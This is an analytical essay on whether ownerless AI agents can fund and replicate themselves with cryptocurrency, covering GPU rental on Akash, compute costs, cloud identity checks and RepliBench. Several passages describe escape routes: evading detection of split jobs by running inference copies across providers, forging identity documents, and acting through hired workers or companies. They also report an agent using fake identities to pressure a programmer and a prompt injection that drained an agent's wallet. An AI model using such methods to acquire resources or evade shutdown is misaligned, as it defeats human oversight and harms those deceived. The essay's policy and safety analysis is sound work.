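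An agent looking for something to buy would find many listings that don't work. In June 2026, Coinbase's catalog of x402 services listed 25,163 offers on Base, but Ling and colleagues traced them to only 811 payment addresses. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. Two addresses accounted for more than three quarters of the listings and together earned about $2,234. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the offers, only 474 responded with a working request for payment.

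Cloudflare may soon add many more sellers, since it already handles traffic for a large number of websites. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* that the company's Monetization Gateway will let those sites charge agents in USDC through x402. Cloudflare is testing the service with eligible buyers and sellers based in the United States and plans to make it widely available by early 2027. An automaton without an owner isn't based anywhere, so it may not qualify. Cloudflare also has a tool that lets an agent prove it acts for a particular user and spend from that person's linked wallet, but like a card for AI agents, this requires a person behind the agent.

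### Did any automaton cover its costs?

An automaton also has to sell something, since it can last only if its expected income covers its running costs. Most sellers earn very little. Bitquery found that the median address receiving payments on Base took in $2.50 in August 2026, and two in five took in less than a dollar. Conway Research complains that the most intelligent systems "cannot buy a $5 server", and the median seller's income that month would have paid for only half a month of one.

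Many of those sellers were abandoned experiments, so the median makes the market look worse than it is for a serious seller. Among addresses that received at least 1,000 payments in July, 97 percent were still receiving them in August, compared with 5 percent of those that received fewer than ten. But the busiest group had only 95 addresses, and Bitquery couldn't tell how many belonged to AI agents.

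Wen hasn't provided much evidence about the automatons themselves. In his February interview he said thousands were running, and mentioned betting on prediction markets and selling software as possible sources of income. He was vague about which of these worked. TBPN Digest explains this by comparing the agents to traders who don't reveal a profitable strategy. That could be true, but someone running an unprofitable project would also have a reason to be vague.

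In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Tiphis writes as "Fortune Cat", an agent that had been running on Conway for more than 230 hours. The post reports a balance of about $7.61 and 371 child agents, all of which had stopped. It lists several "revenue models that actually work", starting with writing articles for tips, but gives no income figures. It ends with a wallet address and a request for a tip.

Readers can't tell whether an agent wrote this post or a person wrote it in an agent's name. Even if the post is accurate, a balance of $7.61 doesn't show a profit. Fortune Cat was ahead if its creator had put in $5, but had lost most of the money if the deposit was $50. Anyone can look up deposits to the address on the blockchain, but a deposit from the creator would look the same as a reader's tip.

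Better evidence of a sale comes from a different service, iLands, where agents run on prepaid credits. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026) describes buying an article from an agent called Sarah Kelly for $5, then paying another $3 for more detail. According to the agent's article, 1,000 credits are worth about a dollar, and a day's activity uses a few hundred to a few thousand. If the agent received the full $8, it could have run for a few days to a few weeks.

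In this case the customer, Bronsdon, confirms the payment, although the running costs still come from the agent's own account. He paid through a card link, so the sale depended on a company that could accept cards. He had also become curious about these agents after a post about one of them drew more than a million views, and finding customers would be harder once the novelty wore off.

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that rents servers with bitcoin and copies itself when it can afford to. The researchers tested it on a replica of the Bitcoin network and the server market before any full-scale live use. Such a test can show that the payments and the copying work, but not that real customers would pay enough to cover the server rent.

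There seems to be no public record of an automaton that covered its costs from sales. Speculation around the idea attracted more money than the known sales did. Cookie reports that a thief took $50,000 in trading fees from a related token project, DAIMON, and that some people suspected its developer of involvement. The $50,000 equals about five to ten months of agent spending by Hodge's low estimate.

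### Vitalik Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, replied to Wen's announcement on 19 February. His post began "Bro, this is wrong", according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026). He objected to lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AI, meaning how much an AI does before people see the results and can correct it. He thought this currently produced mostly "slop" that didn't solve anyone's problems. He wrote that doing this with AI powerful enough to be dangerous meant "maximizing the risk of an irreversible anti-human outcome".

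The rule that an automaton must earn its living makes this concern more pressing. A person who uses an AI assistant will often notice when it does something harmful, but an automaton whose creator has stopped watching can keep running as long as money comes in, even if the money comes from fraud. Christopher was also uneasy that the design puts survival ahead of finishing a task, given how far some AI models have gone in tests to avoid being shut down.

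The project has rules against this. Its "constitution" requires every automaton never to harm people, to earn money only through honest work, and to stop running rather than break the rule against harm. Creators can inspect everything their automatons do, and the software isn't supposed to change the rules. But the rules work only if the AI model follows them, and the project's license allows anyone to copy the code and remove the rules.

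Buterin also disputed the claim that the Automaton was "sovereign", because it relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought that ignoring this dependence encouraged the trust in centralized companies that Ethereum was meant to reduce. His objection holds for Claude and GPT but is weaker for Kimi K2.5, which Conway also offered, because anyone with suitable machines can download and run it. An automaton that bought Kimi from Conway would still depend on Conway.

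Buterin's two objections are somewhat at odds. If Anthropic can cut off an automaton's access to its model, it can stop an automaton that causes harm, provided it notices. A fully independent automaton would be harder to stop. Buterin wanted neither kind. In January 2025 he had warned against creating "independent self-replicating intelligent life" and argued for AI that extends what people can do, like "mecha suits for the human mind".

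Wen doesn't seem to have answered Buterin point by point. In his interview the same day, he presented open source code as a safety measure, arguing that it was better to develop such agents in public than in secret. Publishing the code lets outsiders look for dangerous flaws, but it doesn't show them what thousands of running copies are doing, and it also helps people who want an automaton without a constitution.

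Nader Dabit, a software executive whom Christopher cites, defended the project, arguing that people in cryptocurrency had often made progress by building strange things before anyone understood their use. Christopher agreed that there should be more such experiments, but wanted them in controlled settings. That would address part of Buterin's concern, though an automaton confined to a test couldn't show whether strangers would pay for its work.

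## Renting GPUs with cryptocurrency

Conway's automatons paid for access to models that other companies ran, and those companies could cut them off. To avoid this, an agent has to run a model itself, which requires GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in large AI models. It also needs GPUs to run more copies of itself or train a better model. They would probably be its biggest expense by far.

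The number of GPUs needed depends on the model, which has to fit in their memory. Kimi K2.5, one of the models Conway offered, has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At four bits each, they take up about 500 gigabytes. An H100, a data-center GPU from Nvidia, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight H100s can hold Kimi, but one with four can't. Much smaller models run on a single gaming card, which rents for 36 cents an hour, or about $260 a month, on a marketplace called Akash.

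### How a job runs on Akash

Independent data centers and GPU owners bid on Akash to run customers' software, and customers can pay from a cryptocurrency wallet. Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes the process. The customer writes a file that lists the software, the hardware it needs and the highest price they will pay. They submit it to Akash's blockchain with a deposit, which opens an order for about five minutes. Bids usually arrive within two minutes. Each bidder also puts down a deposit, which it gets back when the bid closes, according to Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?*

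Accepting a bid creates a lease and fixes the price. The customer then sends the full instructions directly to the provider, and the software normally starts within a minute. From then on, the provider earns a payment from the customer's deposit for each new block on the blockchain, about every six seconds. For one H100 at the average price in November 2026, each payment is a little under half a cent.

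A lease ends when the customer or, rarely, the provider closes it, or when the deposit runs out. If either party closes it, the customer gets the unused money back. If the deposit runs out, the software stops immediately, and Akash sends no warning that the balance is low. The minimum deposit of about $5 would run one H100 for less than two hours and an eight-GPU server for 14 minutes. An agent running on the server that didn't top up the deposit in time couldn't restart itself.

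Customers pay in ACT, a non-transferable credit worth about a dollar. They buy it by card or get it by destroying AKT, Akash's own token. Customers could once pay in USDC, but those payments didn't create demand for AKT as use of the marketplace grew (Javed, 2026, *Q1 2026 Report*). An agent with USDC would now have to exchange it for AKT first. Providers can turn the ACT they earn back into AKT, which they presumably sell to pay for electricity.

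Holders of Akash's token, AKT, voted in November 2026 to move it to Solana, another blockchain, and will have two years to transfer their tokens. *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* (Daodu, 2026) reports that moving the marketplace itself requires a separate vote. An agent that keeps its savings in AKT would have to notice the deadline and transfer its tokens in time.

None of these steps requires a person. Akash Network's *Deploy with akt* describes a tool that runs the whole cycle from a single command, and lists a funded account and the software as the requirements for wallet users. AkashGuard, an agent built by a team at a hackathon in February 2026, checks its services every 30 seconds. If it is more than 70 percent confident in its diagnosis of a fault, it closes the lease, posts a new order, accepts a bid and waits for the replacement to start. A hackathon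 project doesn't prove that an agent can do this unattended for a year.

Cryptocurrency may not be the usual way to pay on Akash. Its website lets customers pay by card without a wallet. When Overclock Labs, the company behind Akash, proposed a fee for managing subsidized GPUs, it included 4 percent for processing ordinary money and 1 percent for exchanging dollars for AKT. It would also take these percentages from open-market rentals, which suggests that many customers pay in dollars.

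### How many GPUs Akash has

Akash is small, and counts of its GPUs differ a great deal.

| Source | Period | GPUs on offer | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash's review of 2025 | 2025 | Over 1,000 | 60% on average |
| TokenPost, citing the research firm Messari | First quarter of 2026 | 334 | 84 |
| indiebuidl | June 2026 | 249 | 119 |
| Akash's page for providers | Undated | 452 | Not given |

The first figure comes from Akash Network and the last from its *Monetize Your Compute Infrastructure*, which reports 62 providers. TokenPost gives a utilization rate of 33.7 percent, but 84 out of 334 is 25 percent. indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026) is a personal blog, though its count comes from Akash's data feed.

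Subsidies probably explain much of the fall from 2025. According to Akash Network's *Provider Incentive Pilot 3*, the previous pilot committed $10.3 million to 808 GPUs. It secured the 456 H100s among them for an average of just over nine months, and the rest for a year. Customers' total spending on Akash since it opened didn't pass $5 million until early 2026. According to a later request for community funding, not extending contracts for the most popular chips risked "a drop in network capacity".

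In May 2026, customers used 72 percent of the GPUs that Akash still subsidizes, up from 59 percent in February, and those GPUs brought in about $4,950 a day, according to Akash Network's *PIP Spot and Reservation Revenue Share Proposal* (2026).

No comparable count of a large cloud company's GPUs seems to be public, but these companies are far larger than Akash. The four largest planned to spend $725 billion on data centers in 2026, according to *Fink Flags Compute Shortage That Decentralized Networks Are Racing to Fill* (2026). ABCI 3.0, a Japanese research system, has 6,128 H200s, a newer chip than the H100, according to State of AI's *Compute Index*. That is about 14 times the highest of the three 2026 figures for all of Akash.

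### Prices and terms at the large clouds

Renting an H100 on Akash cost an average of $2.73 an hour on 3 November 2026, with bids from $2.04 to $3.16. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) compares this with list prices at the large clouds. The article appears on the website of Akash, which competes with those clouds. The monthly costs below assume 720 hours of use at the article's hourly rates.

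| Seller | One GPU for an hour | One eight-GPU server for a month | A hundred servers for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | $2.73 | $15,725 | $1.57 million |
| Amazon (AWS) | $6.88 | $39,629 | $3.96 million |
| Google Cloud | $11.06 | $63,706 | $6.37 million |
| Microsoft Azure | $12.29 | $70,790 | $7.08 million |

Few large customers pay those list prices. Across the market, committing for one year cuts the price by about 28 percent, and for three years by about half. AWS and Azure also rent out unused machines at 60 to 80 percent off, but can take them back at short notice. At that discount, an H100 at AWS would cost between $1.38 and $2.75 an hour, which is the same as Akash or cheaper.

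The large clouds also offer more services, security certifications and guarantees about where data is stored, but they want to know who is paying. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses and device identifiers among the information cloud companies keep. An agent with only a wallet couldn't get AWS's discount, so Akash's price may still be better for it.

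### What an agent has to earn

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu and colleagues define the point at which an agent can pay its own way. Over a chosen period, such as a week, its expected revenue *E*[*R*] must at least equal its running costs:

*E*[*R*] ≥ inference + tools + servers + transactions + retries

The agent's costs include inference (running the model), tools (outside services), servers (ordinary computing and storage), transactions (cryptocurrency fees), and retries (money wasted on work that failed).

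An agent that runs Kimi on one eight-GPU server from Akash for a month would pay $15,725 in rent, which counts as inference and shouldn't be counted again under servers. Hypothetical amounts of $500 for tools, $50 for a small ordinary server and $25 for transaction fees bring the total to $16,300. Failed work doesn't raise the bill on a server rented for the whole month, but it uses up hours the agent could have sold, which has much the same effect. If that adds 10 percent, the agent has to earn $17,930, or about $600 a day.

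With a hundred servers and everything else scaled up to match, the figure is about $1.79 million a month.

There is very little evidence of what agents earn. The best figure in Qu and colleagues comes from a LinkedIn post by a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. They also mention MiniMax M2.5, a model that costs roughly a dollar an hour to run. If the blogging agent had used it around the clock, inference would have cost $168, leaving $32 for everything else. So a small agent might just break even in a good week. To pay for the eight-GPU server, it would have to earn 21 times as much, and there may not be enough demand for its blog posts.

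The rent for one server is also more than the $5,000 to $11,000 a month that Hodge estimated all agents together spend through x402. A hundred servers would cost at least 140 times that estimate, and about 13 times the monthly average under his permissive test. But Hodge counted only x402 payments, so his data wouldn't include an agent that rented GPUs on Akash with AKT, or whose owner paid by card.

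An agent that meets the condition can still run out of money, because the condition concerns averages. Income from odd jobs is uneven, but rent is due every six seconds, so the agent needs savings for weeks when it earns less than the rent.

Qu and colleagues point out that an agent doesn't have to be profitable all the time or at every kind of work. It could rent GPUs only when it had a paying job. Running the eight-GPU server for 16 hours a day instead of 24 cuts the monthly rent to $10,483. The agent would still need a cheap server that stayed on, such as the $50 one, to look for work and restart the large server.

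### From one server to a hundred

An agent couldn't rent 100 servers with eight H100s each on Akash, because the network had fewer than 800 GPUs of all kinds in each 2026 count. Those 800 H100s would cost about $52,400 a day, more than ten times the revenue from all the subsidized GPUs during May.

The deposit also grows with the number of servers. Akash recommends that long-running services deposit enough for 30 to 90 days, which is between $15,700 and $47,200 for one eight-GPU server and between $1.57 million and $4.7 million for a hundred. The agent must have this money before it has earned anything from the servers. The deposit is refundable if the agent closes the leases early, but the agent can't spend it on anything else in the meantime.

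Large orders usually involve a contract. On Akash, customers who want a dedicated group of connected servers must fill in a form and wait for a quote, according to Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing*. Overclock Labs proposed keeping 30 percent of the revenue from reserved subsidized GPUs, compared with 10 percent from open-market rentals. Of the extra 20 percentage points, 10 would be for finding customers and selling to them directly, and 10 for the financial risk the company takes by guaranteeing the service.

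Elsewhere, more than 300 companies sell GPU capacity, each with its own minimum commitment. Nexithon Technologies' *Hyperbolic's $30M Bet That GPU Capacity Becomes a Traded Market* (2026) gives the example of a team that needs 128 H100s for six weeks. That is less than a sixth of the GPUs a hundred servers would require. The team has to negotiate with several sellers and may end up paying for capacity it doesn't use. An agent could negotiate by email but, as with a landlord, would need someone else to sign the contracts.

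Sellers have been able to choose their customers because GPUs are scarce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that every type of GPU available without a long contract was sold out in early 2026, and that the price of H100s on one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. Akash lists its newest chips, such as the B200 and B300, without a price, and customers have to request access. A press release from the GPU seller Fluence, carried by Fortune (2026), describes data centers waiting for the customers who will pay the most. Fluence sells auctions as the remedy, so it has an interest in describing the problem this way.

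The shortage is worse for some chips than others. H200 supply loosened in August 2026, according to Akash Network (2026), but typical H100 prices were still about 10 percent higher in September than three months earlier. A seller with idle machines has more reason to accept an unusual customer.

Akash also plans a market where buyers can agree a price now for GPU time in a future month. Overclock Labs' *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute* (2026) announced the market on 17 November, but it hasn't opened. Fixing a price in advance could protect an agent from a sudden rise, if sellers trusted the agent to pay when the month came.

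Training a big model takes many GPUs with very fast connections between them, so buyers want them in one building. Separate copies of an agent barely need to communicate, so each could rent its own server from a different provider, and the group could grow without placing one large order. Qu and colleagues expect such a group to survive if it starts new copies faster than hosts shut old ones down. But each copy that runs a model like Kimi would have to earn about $18,000 a month, or another copy would have to pay for it.

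### Should cloud companies have to check their customers?

The US Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal for identity checks on foreign cloud customers would also have applied to American companies' foreign resellers. It would have required reports when foreigners used American clouds to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal had not become law by March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. That didn't end the proposed identity checks, which rest on an order from January 2021.

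The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that other industries already check their customers in this way, and that checks would help cloud companies spot customers who posed a risk of fraud, theft, terrorism or harm to national security. The GRU's rented servers are a good example of such a risk. Under these checks, "Carrie Feehan" would have had to provide a document as well as an email address.

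The main objection is the cost of compliance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's summary, calls the duties significant and says the definition of a large AI model is broad enough to cover any sufficiently large model. A cloud company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking, so it would probably have to question Americans too. Customers who didn't want to answer could rent from a foreign company with no American ties. Others could cheat, as North Korean hackers did when they passed exchanges' checks with doctored photographs.

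These objections are more persuasive for a $50 server than for a hundred GPU servers. An identity check adds almost nothing to the cost of an order worth $1.57 million a month, and the seller would probably insist on one anyway.

The proposal covers anyone who rents out basic computing that customers can use to run their own software. Read literally, that could include a small American data center that sells through Akash and may know a customer only by a wallet address. The data center would have to start asking for names or leave the checks to the marketplace. An agent acting alone would lose access to any provider that complied.

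### Could providers spot one large job split into many?

A rule that applies only above a certain size gives customers a reason to stay below it. In banking, splitting a large cash deposit into small ones to avoid a report is called structuring. Seferis and Fist examine the same tactic in AI training, where a developer might divide a job among several accounts or cloud companies. They conclude that providers could probably detect it, but they base this on a logical argument and haven't tested it on real customers.

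One method for detecting training jobs uses measurements that cloud companies mostly collect already and doesn't require reading the customer's code or data. It sets limits on three quantities for each job: the total number of calculations, the number per second, and the speed of the connections between servers. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds one or two counts as possible training. The method then adds up a customer's suspicious jobs, including those that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the total is too high, somebody inspects the customer.

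Disguising a training run doesn't help much, because a developer can add fake activity to make it look like a weather simulation but can't remove the calculations that training needs. A developer could get around the limits by training slowly, but Seferis and Fist would set them so that a leading model took at least three years to train, by which time it would be out of date.

The 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, and Seferis and Fist suggest flagging single jobs at a hundredth of that, 10²⁴. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision common in training. A hundred eight-GPU servers could therefore do about 2 × 10²⁴ in a month, enough to be flagged, but would take about four years to reach 10²⁶. One server would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ and about four centuries to reach 10²⁶. Three dozen servers would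 pass 10²⁴ in the second month.

The method also depends on conditions that don't all hold. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten companies can host the largest training jobs, that these companies know who their customers are, and that they share reports with each other or a regulator. They write that cloud companies already have to verify identities, but the American proposal to require this was still unfinished in 2025. Without reliable identities, one customer using twenty names would look like twenty customers. Report sharing is also only partly in place.

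Seferis and Fist acknowledge one technical weakness. If developers learn to train parts of a model separately, with almost no communication between them, the side-by-side jobs will no longer look connected. The experiments they cite cut communication about 500-fold, but used only four servers with eight GPUs each and models far smaller than the leading ones. At the scale of a leading model, even a thousandth of the usual traffic would be large and regular enough to notice.

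An agent that rented GPUs only to run more copies of itself would largely escape this kind of detection, because each copy would do inference rather than training. The copies would not need to exchange much data, and each would be a small customer of a different provider. Their payments might still connect them if they all came from wallets that the same source had funded.

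## Does an AI agent have to convert to ordinary money?

An AI agent can rent GPUs on Akash with cryptocurrency without ever holding dollars, leaving any conversion to the data center. If it could buy everything it needed this way, it would never have to go through an exchange's identity check. Whether this is possible depends mostly on what the agent wants to buy.

### The case that cryptocurrency is enough

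*Self-Sovereign Agent* argues most directly that an AI agent needn't convert to ordinary money. Qu and colleagues consider agents that earn and spend money to keep themselves running without continuing human help. Such an agent has no legal identity and would struggle to use a bank, so it depends on sellers that take cryptocurrency. They think a growing number of these sellers already offer the inference and servers it needs. Customers would also pay the agent in cryptocurrency, so it could both earn and spend without ordinary money.

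Marino and Juels add that the growing popularity of stablecoins may limit the need for exchanges, presumably because someone who can pay with a digital dollar has less reason to exchange it for one in a bank. They acknowledge that issuers can freeze stablecoins but note that money launderers still like them, which suggests that the power to freeze has limits.

Qu and colleagues also consider the objection that cloud companies or governments would shut such agents out. They answer that central control "affects prevalence, not existence", since an agent can spread itself over several hosts and countries. That is an easy standard to meet, because one small agent surviving on a cheap server would be enough, even if no agent could ever buy a building. Much of the disagreement about whether cryptocurrency is enough arises because some people are asking whether an agent can survive and others are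 asking whether it can grow.

Even an agent's survival depends on its suppliers' choices. OpenRouter, for example, sells access to models for cryptocurrency. OpenRouter's *Crypto API* now says that the company has removed the feature that let software start such a purchase by itself, because Coinbase had retired the service behind it. Customers have to use a web page instead, and an agent that can operate a browser might be able to do that. Neither company made its change to keep agents out, but an agent that relied on the old method would have run out of credit unless somebody noticed.

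### Who controls the machines

In their survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) reply to the popular claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. Juels, who takes the dangers of agents with wallets seriously, helped write and edit this survey too.

The survey distinguishes two meanings of "autonomous". AI researchers use the word for a system that acts on its own perception and learning, as modern agents largely do. To blockchain developers, it means a program that nobody can tamper with or shut down. An ordinary agent doesn't meet that definition, because whoever runs its server can switch it off. A wallet lets software pay without a person approving each payment, which ordinary payment systems can also do, but it doesn't provide either kind of autonomy.

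This is right, but it doesn't show that an agent needs fiat money. An agent could depend completely on its host and still pay that host in USDC every month. Qu and colleagues agree that a host can stop an agent however much money it has, and they propose running copies elsewhere. Cryptocurrency helps with that only if the next host also accepts it and doesn't ask for a document.

Some developers try to reduce the host's power with trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a computer chip that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, describes agents that create and keep their wallet keys inside one, so that even the person who launched the agent can't extract them. This could protect an agent's savings from a dishonest host. But the host can still cut the power, and if the only copy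 of the key is in that chip, the savings become inaccessible.

The one real advantage Allen and colleagues see in blockchain payments is that the network processes an agent's payment like anyone else's. The seller and the company that issued the stablecoin can still treat it differently.

### What sellers want besides payment

A seller that accepts cryptocurrency may still require customers to identify themselves. Cloudflare accepts USDC through Stripe for one-time charges, subscriptions and usage-based bills. Helius, which sells developers access to the Solana blockchain, also accepts USDC, but its *Getting Started with Crypto Payments* tells buyers to enter a name and billing address and to authorize automatic withdrawals from their wallet. An agent without an owner can't truthfully provide those details, the same problem it has when registering a domain.

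Other sellers object to AI agents regardless of how the agents pay. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, after asking Meta to remove Amazon's site from it altogether (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Meta said users had to approve every transaction. Amazon could not verify this or tell who was really buying (Daodu, 2026, *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto*). JPMorgan Chase has barred outside agents from its customers' accounts.

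Proof, a small Boston company, wants to solve this with x401, a protocol that lets a website ask whom an agent represents. The answer must be traceable to a person's government ID and biometric signature. This might persuade more sellers to admit agents that have owners. It would make things worse for an agent without an owner, because a site that accepts x402 payments could still use x401 to refuse it. It is too early to know whether many sellers will adopt x401.

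The table roughly shows how these demands change with the purchase. Nobody seems to have surveyed the sellers of chips, electricity and premises, so those rows are based on how such sales usually work.

| Purchase | Who takes cryptocurrency | Who can be the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Conway and some sellers on x402 | Sometimes just a wallet |
| One server | Akash and some ordinary hosts | A wallet on Akash; many hosts want a card and billing address |
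| A hundred GPU servers | A few sellers, by negotiation | Usually someone who can sign a contract |
| Chips in bulk | Possibly some resellers | A person or company that can take delivery |
| Electricity | Very few utilities | The account holder at a particular address |
| Premises | Occasional landlords | A tenant who can sign a lease |
| Human labor | Workers willing to be paid that way | Sometimes just a wallet, though a hiring site may want an account |

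### Chips, electricity and premises

When an agent rents a server, the hourly price covers the chips, the power, the building and the staff who replace broken parts, and the provider has the lease and the bank account. An agent would want to buy these things separately only if it needed more computing capacity than hosts would rent to it, or wanted to stop depending on hosts.

Electricity would be a small part of the cost. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a hundred of them need about a megawatt, not counting cooling, or 720,000 kilowatt-hours over a 720-hour month. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $72,000, less than 5 percent of the $1.57 million needed to rent the same servers on Akash. But a utility delivers power to a building and bills whoever is responsible for it. Even a utility that accepted bitcoin would want to know whose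 building it was, and a new megawatt connection normally involves an application and a contract.

The chips cost far more. At a hypothetical $25,000 each, the 800 H100s in those servers would come to $20 million, or a little over a year's rent at Akash's price. If the seller used Stripe's stablecoin checkout, which has a limit of $10,000 per transaction, the agent would have to make 2,000 payments. A seller that took $20 million in one transfer would have good reason to ask where the money came from. US export controls also restrict where the most advanced AI chips can go, so a careful seller has to ask where the chips are going and who will use them. A secondhand dealer might ask fewer questions but would still need a delivery address.

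Then someone has to house the chips. A data center that rents out space and power for customers' own machines would save the agent from dealing separately with a landlord and a utility. The operator would still require a customer who can sign for the space and a list of people allowed to enter.

Owning chips wouldn't free the agent from other people's control either. An agent can't legally own anything, so in practice whoever has the key to the room controls the chips. The agent would depend on a landlord, a power supplier and a technician instead of a hosting company. If the technician sold the chips, the agent couldn't sue in its own name to get them back. For most purposes it would do better to keep renting. This helps Qu and colleagues' argument, because rented computing is also what cryptocurrency buys most easily.

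### An agent compared with a thief

The Bitfinex couple needed dollars to pay their bills in New York. An AI agent doesn't need an apartment, food or a car. Its largest expense is computing, and it doesn't need home deliveries like the Walmart order that led investigators to the couple's home. Police can't imprison it, and if they shut down one copy, another may keep running elsewhere.

But Lichtenstein had a driver's license, a bank account and a home address. Those let him sell bitcoin through an exchange in his own name, which an agent acting alone couldn't do. He could also leave his coins untouched for years, while an agent that stops paying for its server stops running. Hu and Fangting imagine an agent restarting decades later when somebody refills its wallet, but that would require somebody to refill it and its files to survive.

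A thief's wallet can be traced to a name, but if an agent's owner is dead or unknown, there may be no name to find. Allen and colleagues point out that the US rules on money transmitters exclude people who merely use cryptocurrency. If no human directs an agent's payments, they write, it is unclear whom the authorities could hold responsible. However, the authorities might not need to hold anyone responsible, because they could ask a host to switch off the server or a stablecoin issuer to freeze the address. They would need only an internet address or a wallet to make either request.

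Converting to ordinary money is a serious question only for an agent that has no owner, or whose owner doesn't want to be found. An agent with a lawful job and a known owner can use the owner's card, bank account and mailing address, so for that agent cryptocurrency is just a convenient way to make very small payments.

### RepliBench and identity checks

Renting a server or getting past an identity check also takes skill. *RepliBench*, published in 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested how much of that skill AI models had. The researchers wanted to know whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet without help. They decided that it would need to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), get money and computing power, install itself on new machines, and stay there without people regaining control.

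They built 20 groups of tasks around these abilities. In one, the model had to open an account with Amazon's cloud service, including email and text message verification. In another, it had to produce a fake identity document and a matching selfie that would fool a simple identity check. The researchers imitated outside services where possible so that the models wouldn't deceive real companies.

The seven models tested were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, choosing a machine of the right size and making cryptocurrency payments. Some also persuaded simulated people to give them money. The models failed the identity check completely. Several used basic graphics code to draw crude, unconvincing identity cards.

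In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. With the hardest versions of the tasks, the number of groups fell to nine. Ten attempts is generous for tasks such as opening an account, since a real company might block a customer after the first failure. But some models refused tasks or skipped parts that seemed unethical, so their scores may understate their abilities.

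The institute concluded that models would face "significant barriers" in traditional finance without "human enablers". It also expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially, because better image generators had come out since the tests. The models that failed were from early 2025, so their failure shouldn't reassure anyone at the end of 2026. In August 2026, Allen and colleagues still cited the study as evidence that models couldn't copy themselves onto outside machines and had particular trouble with identity verification.

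The AI Security Institute published later results in its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which covers two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). On 11 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They were best at getting money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. These averages don't show how the models did on identity checks alone.

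The tests were also simpler than a real attempt, in which an agent would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If it had five steps, each with an independent 60 percent chance of success, it would complete all five about 8 percent of the time. It could try again, but each failure might attract attention. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try.

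The AI Security Institute doesn't seem to have published newer RepliBench scores. However, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, an agent created fake online identities to pressure a real programmer into accepting malicious code, and the programmer refused, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

Even if an agent passed an identity check, the exchange could ask for more documents later, as exchanges did with the Bitfinex couple's accounts in other people's names.

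### Hiring people

Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a site where AI agents hire people for physical tasks. A worker could plug in a server, look at a building or sign for a delivery. If the agent paid in USDC, the worker would handle any conversion to ordinary money, using their own name and bank account.

The exposure depends on the job. A courier may know only a street address and the size of a box. Someone who signs a lease or opens an exchange account has given their name to a landlord or a bank, and would have to explain whose money it is if police ask. They probably have the agent's messages and the cryptocurrency address their payment came from. Police could use that address to trace the agent's other payments, and perhaps its host.

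The agent also has to trust the worker. Marino and Juels think smart contracts, blockchain programs that hold coins and release them when set conditions are met, can help people and agents deal with each other without trust. The worker can see that the money is there and that the agent can't take it back. This works well if the job takes place on the blockchain, where the program can check the result. For a parcel, the program needs outside information. Allen and colleagues explain that the services supplying such information can prove which website it came from but not that it is true. A courier's record might show that somebody signed for a box of chips, but the contract couldn't verify whether the worker then sold them.

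AI agents can be cheated even when no physical goods are being delivered. Marino and Juels describe an attacker who inserted a command that tricked an agent called AIxbt into sending away about $100,000 in ether.

Workers also have reason to be careful, since someone who changes stolen coins into dollars for an agent may face charges like those against Tian and Li. An agent that earned its coins honestly should find workers, like brokers, easier and cheaper to hire.

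The workers might not know they are taking part in a crime. Hu and Fangting draw on work by Krook about an AI "criminal mastermind" that divides a crime into errands and hires a different person for each. No worker knows enough to be guilty, and the law doesn't recognize an AI system as having criminal intent. Qu and colleagues imagine an agent that sells drugs in much the same way. These are thought experiments, and neither work reports a real case.

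Using more people also creates more ways for the arrangement to fail. Suppose an agent relies on 20 workers, and each has a 1 percent chance per month of quitting, stealing from it or going to the police. If those risks are independent, the chance that none of this happens in a year is about 9 percent. The agent could replace a worker who quits, but it couldn't undo a report to the police.

### Working through a company

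A company is much more useful to an ambitious agent than a series of hired workers, because it can sign a lease, open an electricity account, import chips, employ people and hold dollars. Wen already played part of this role for Conway's automatons by dealing with their suppliers.

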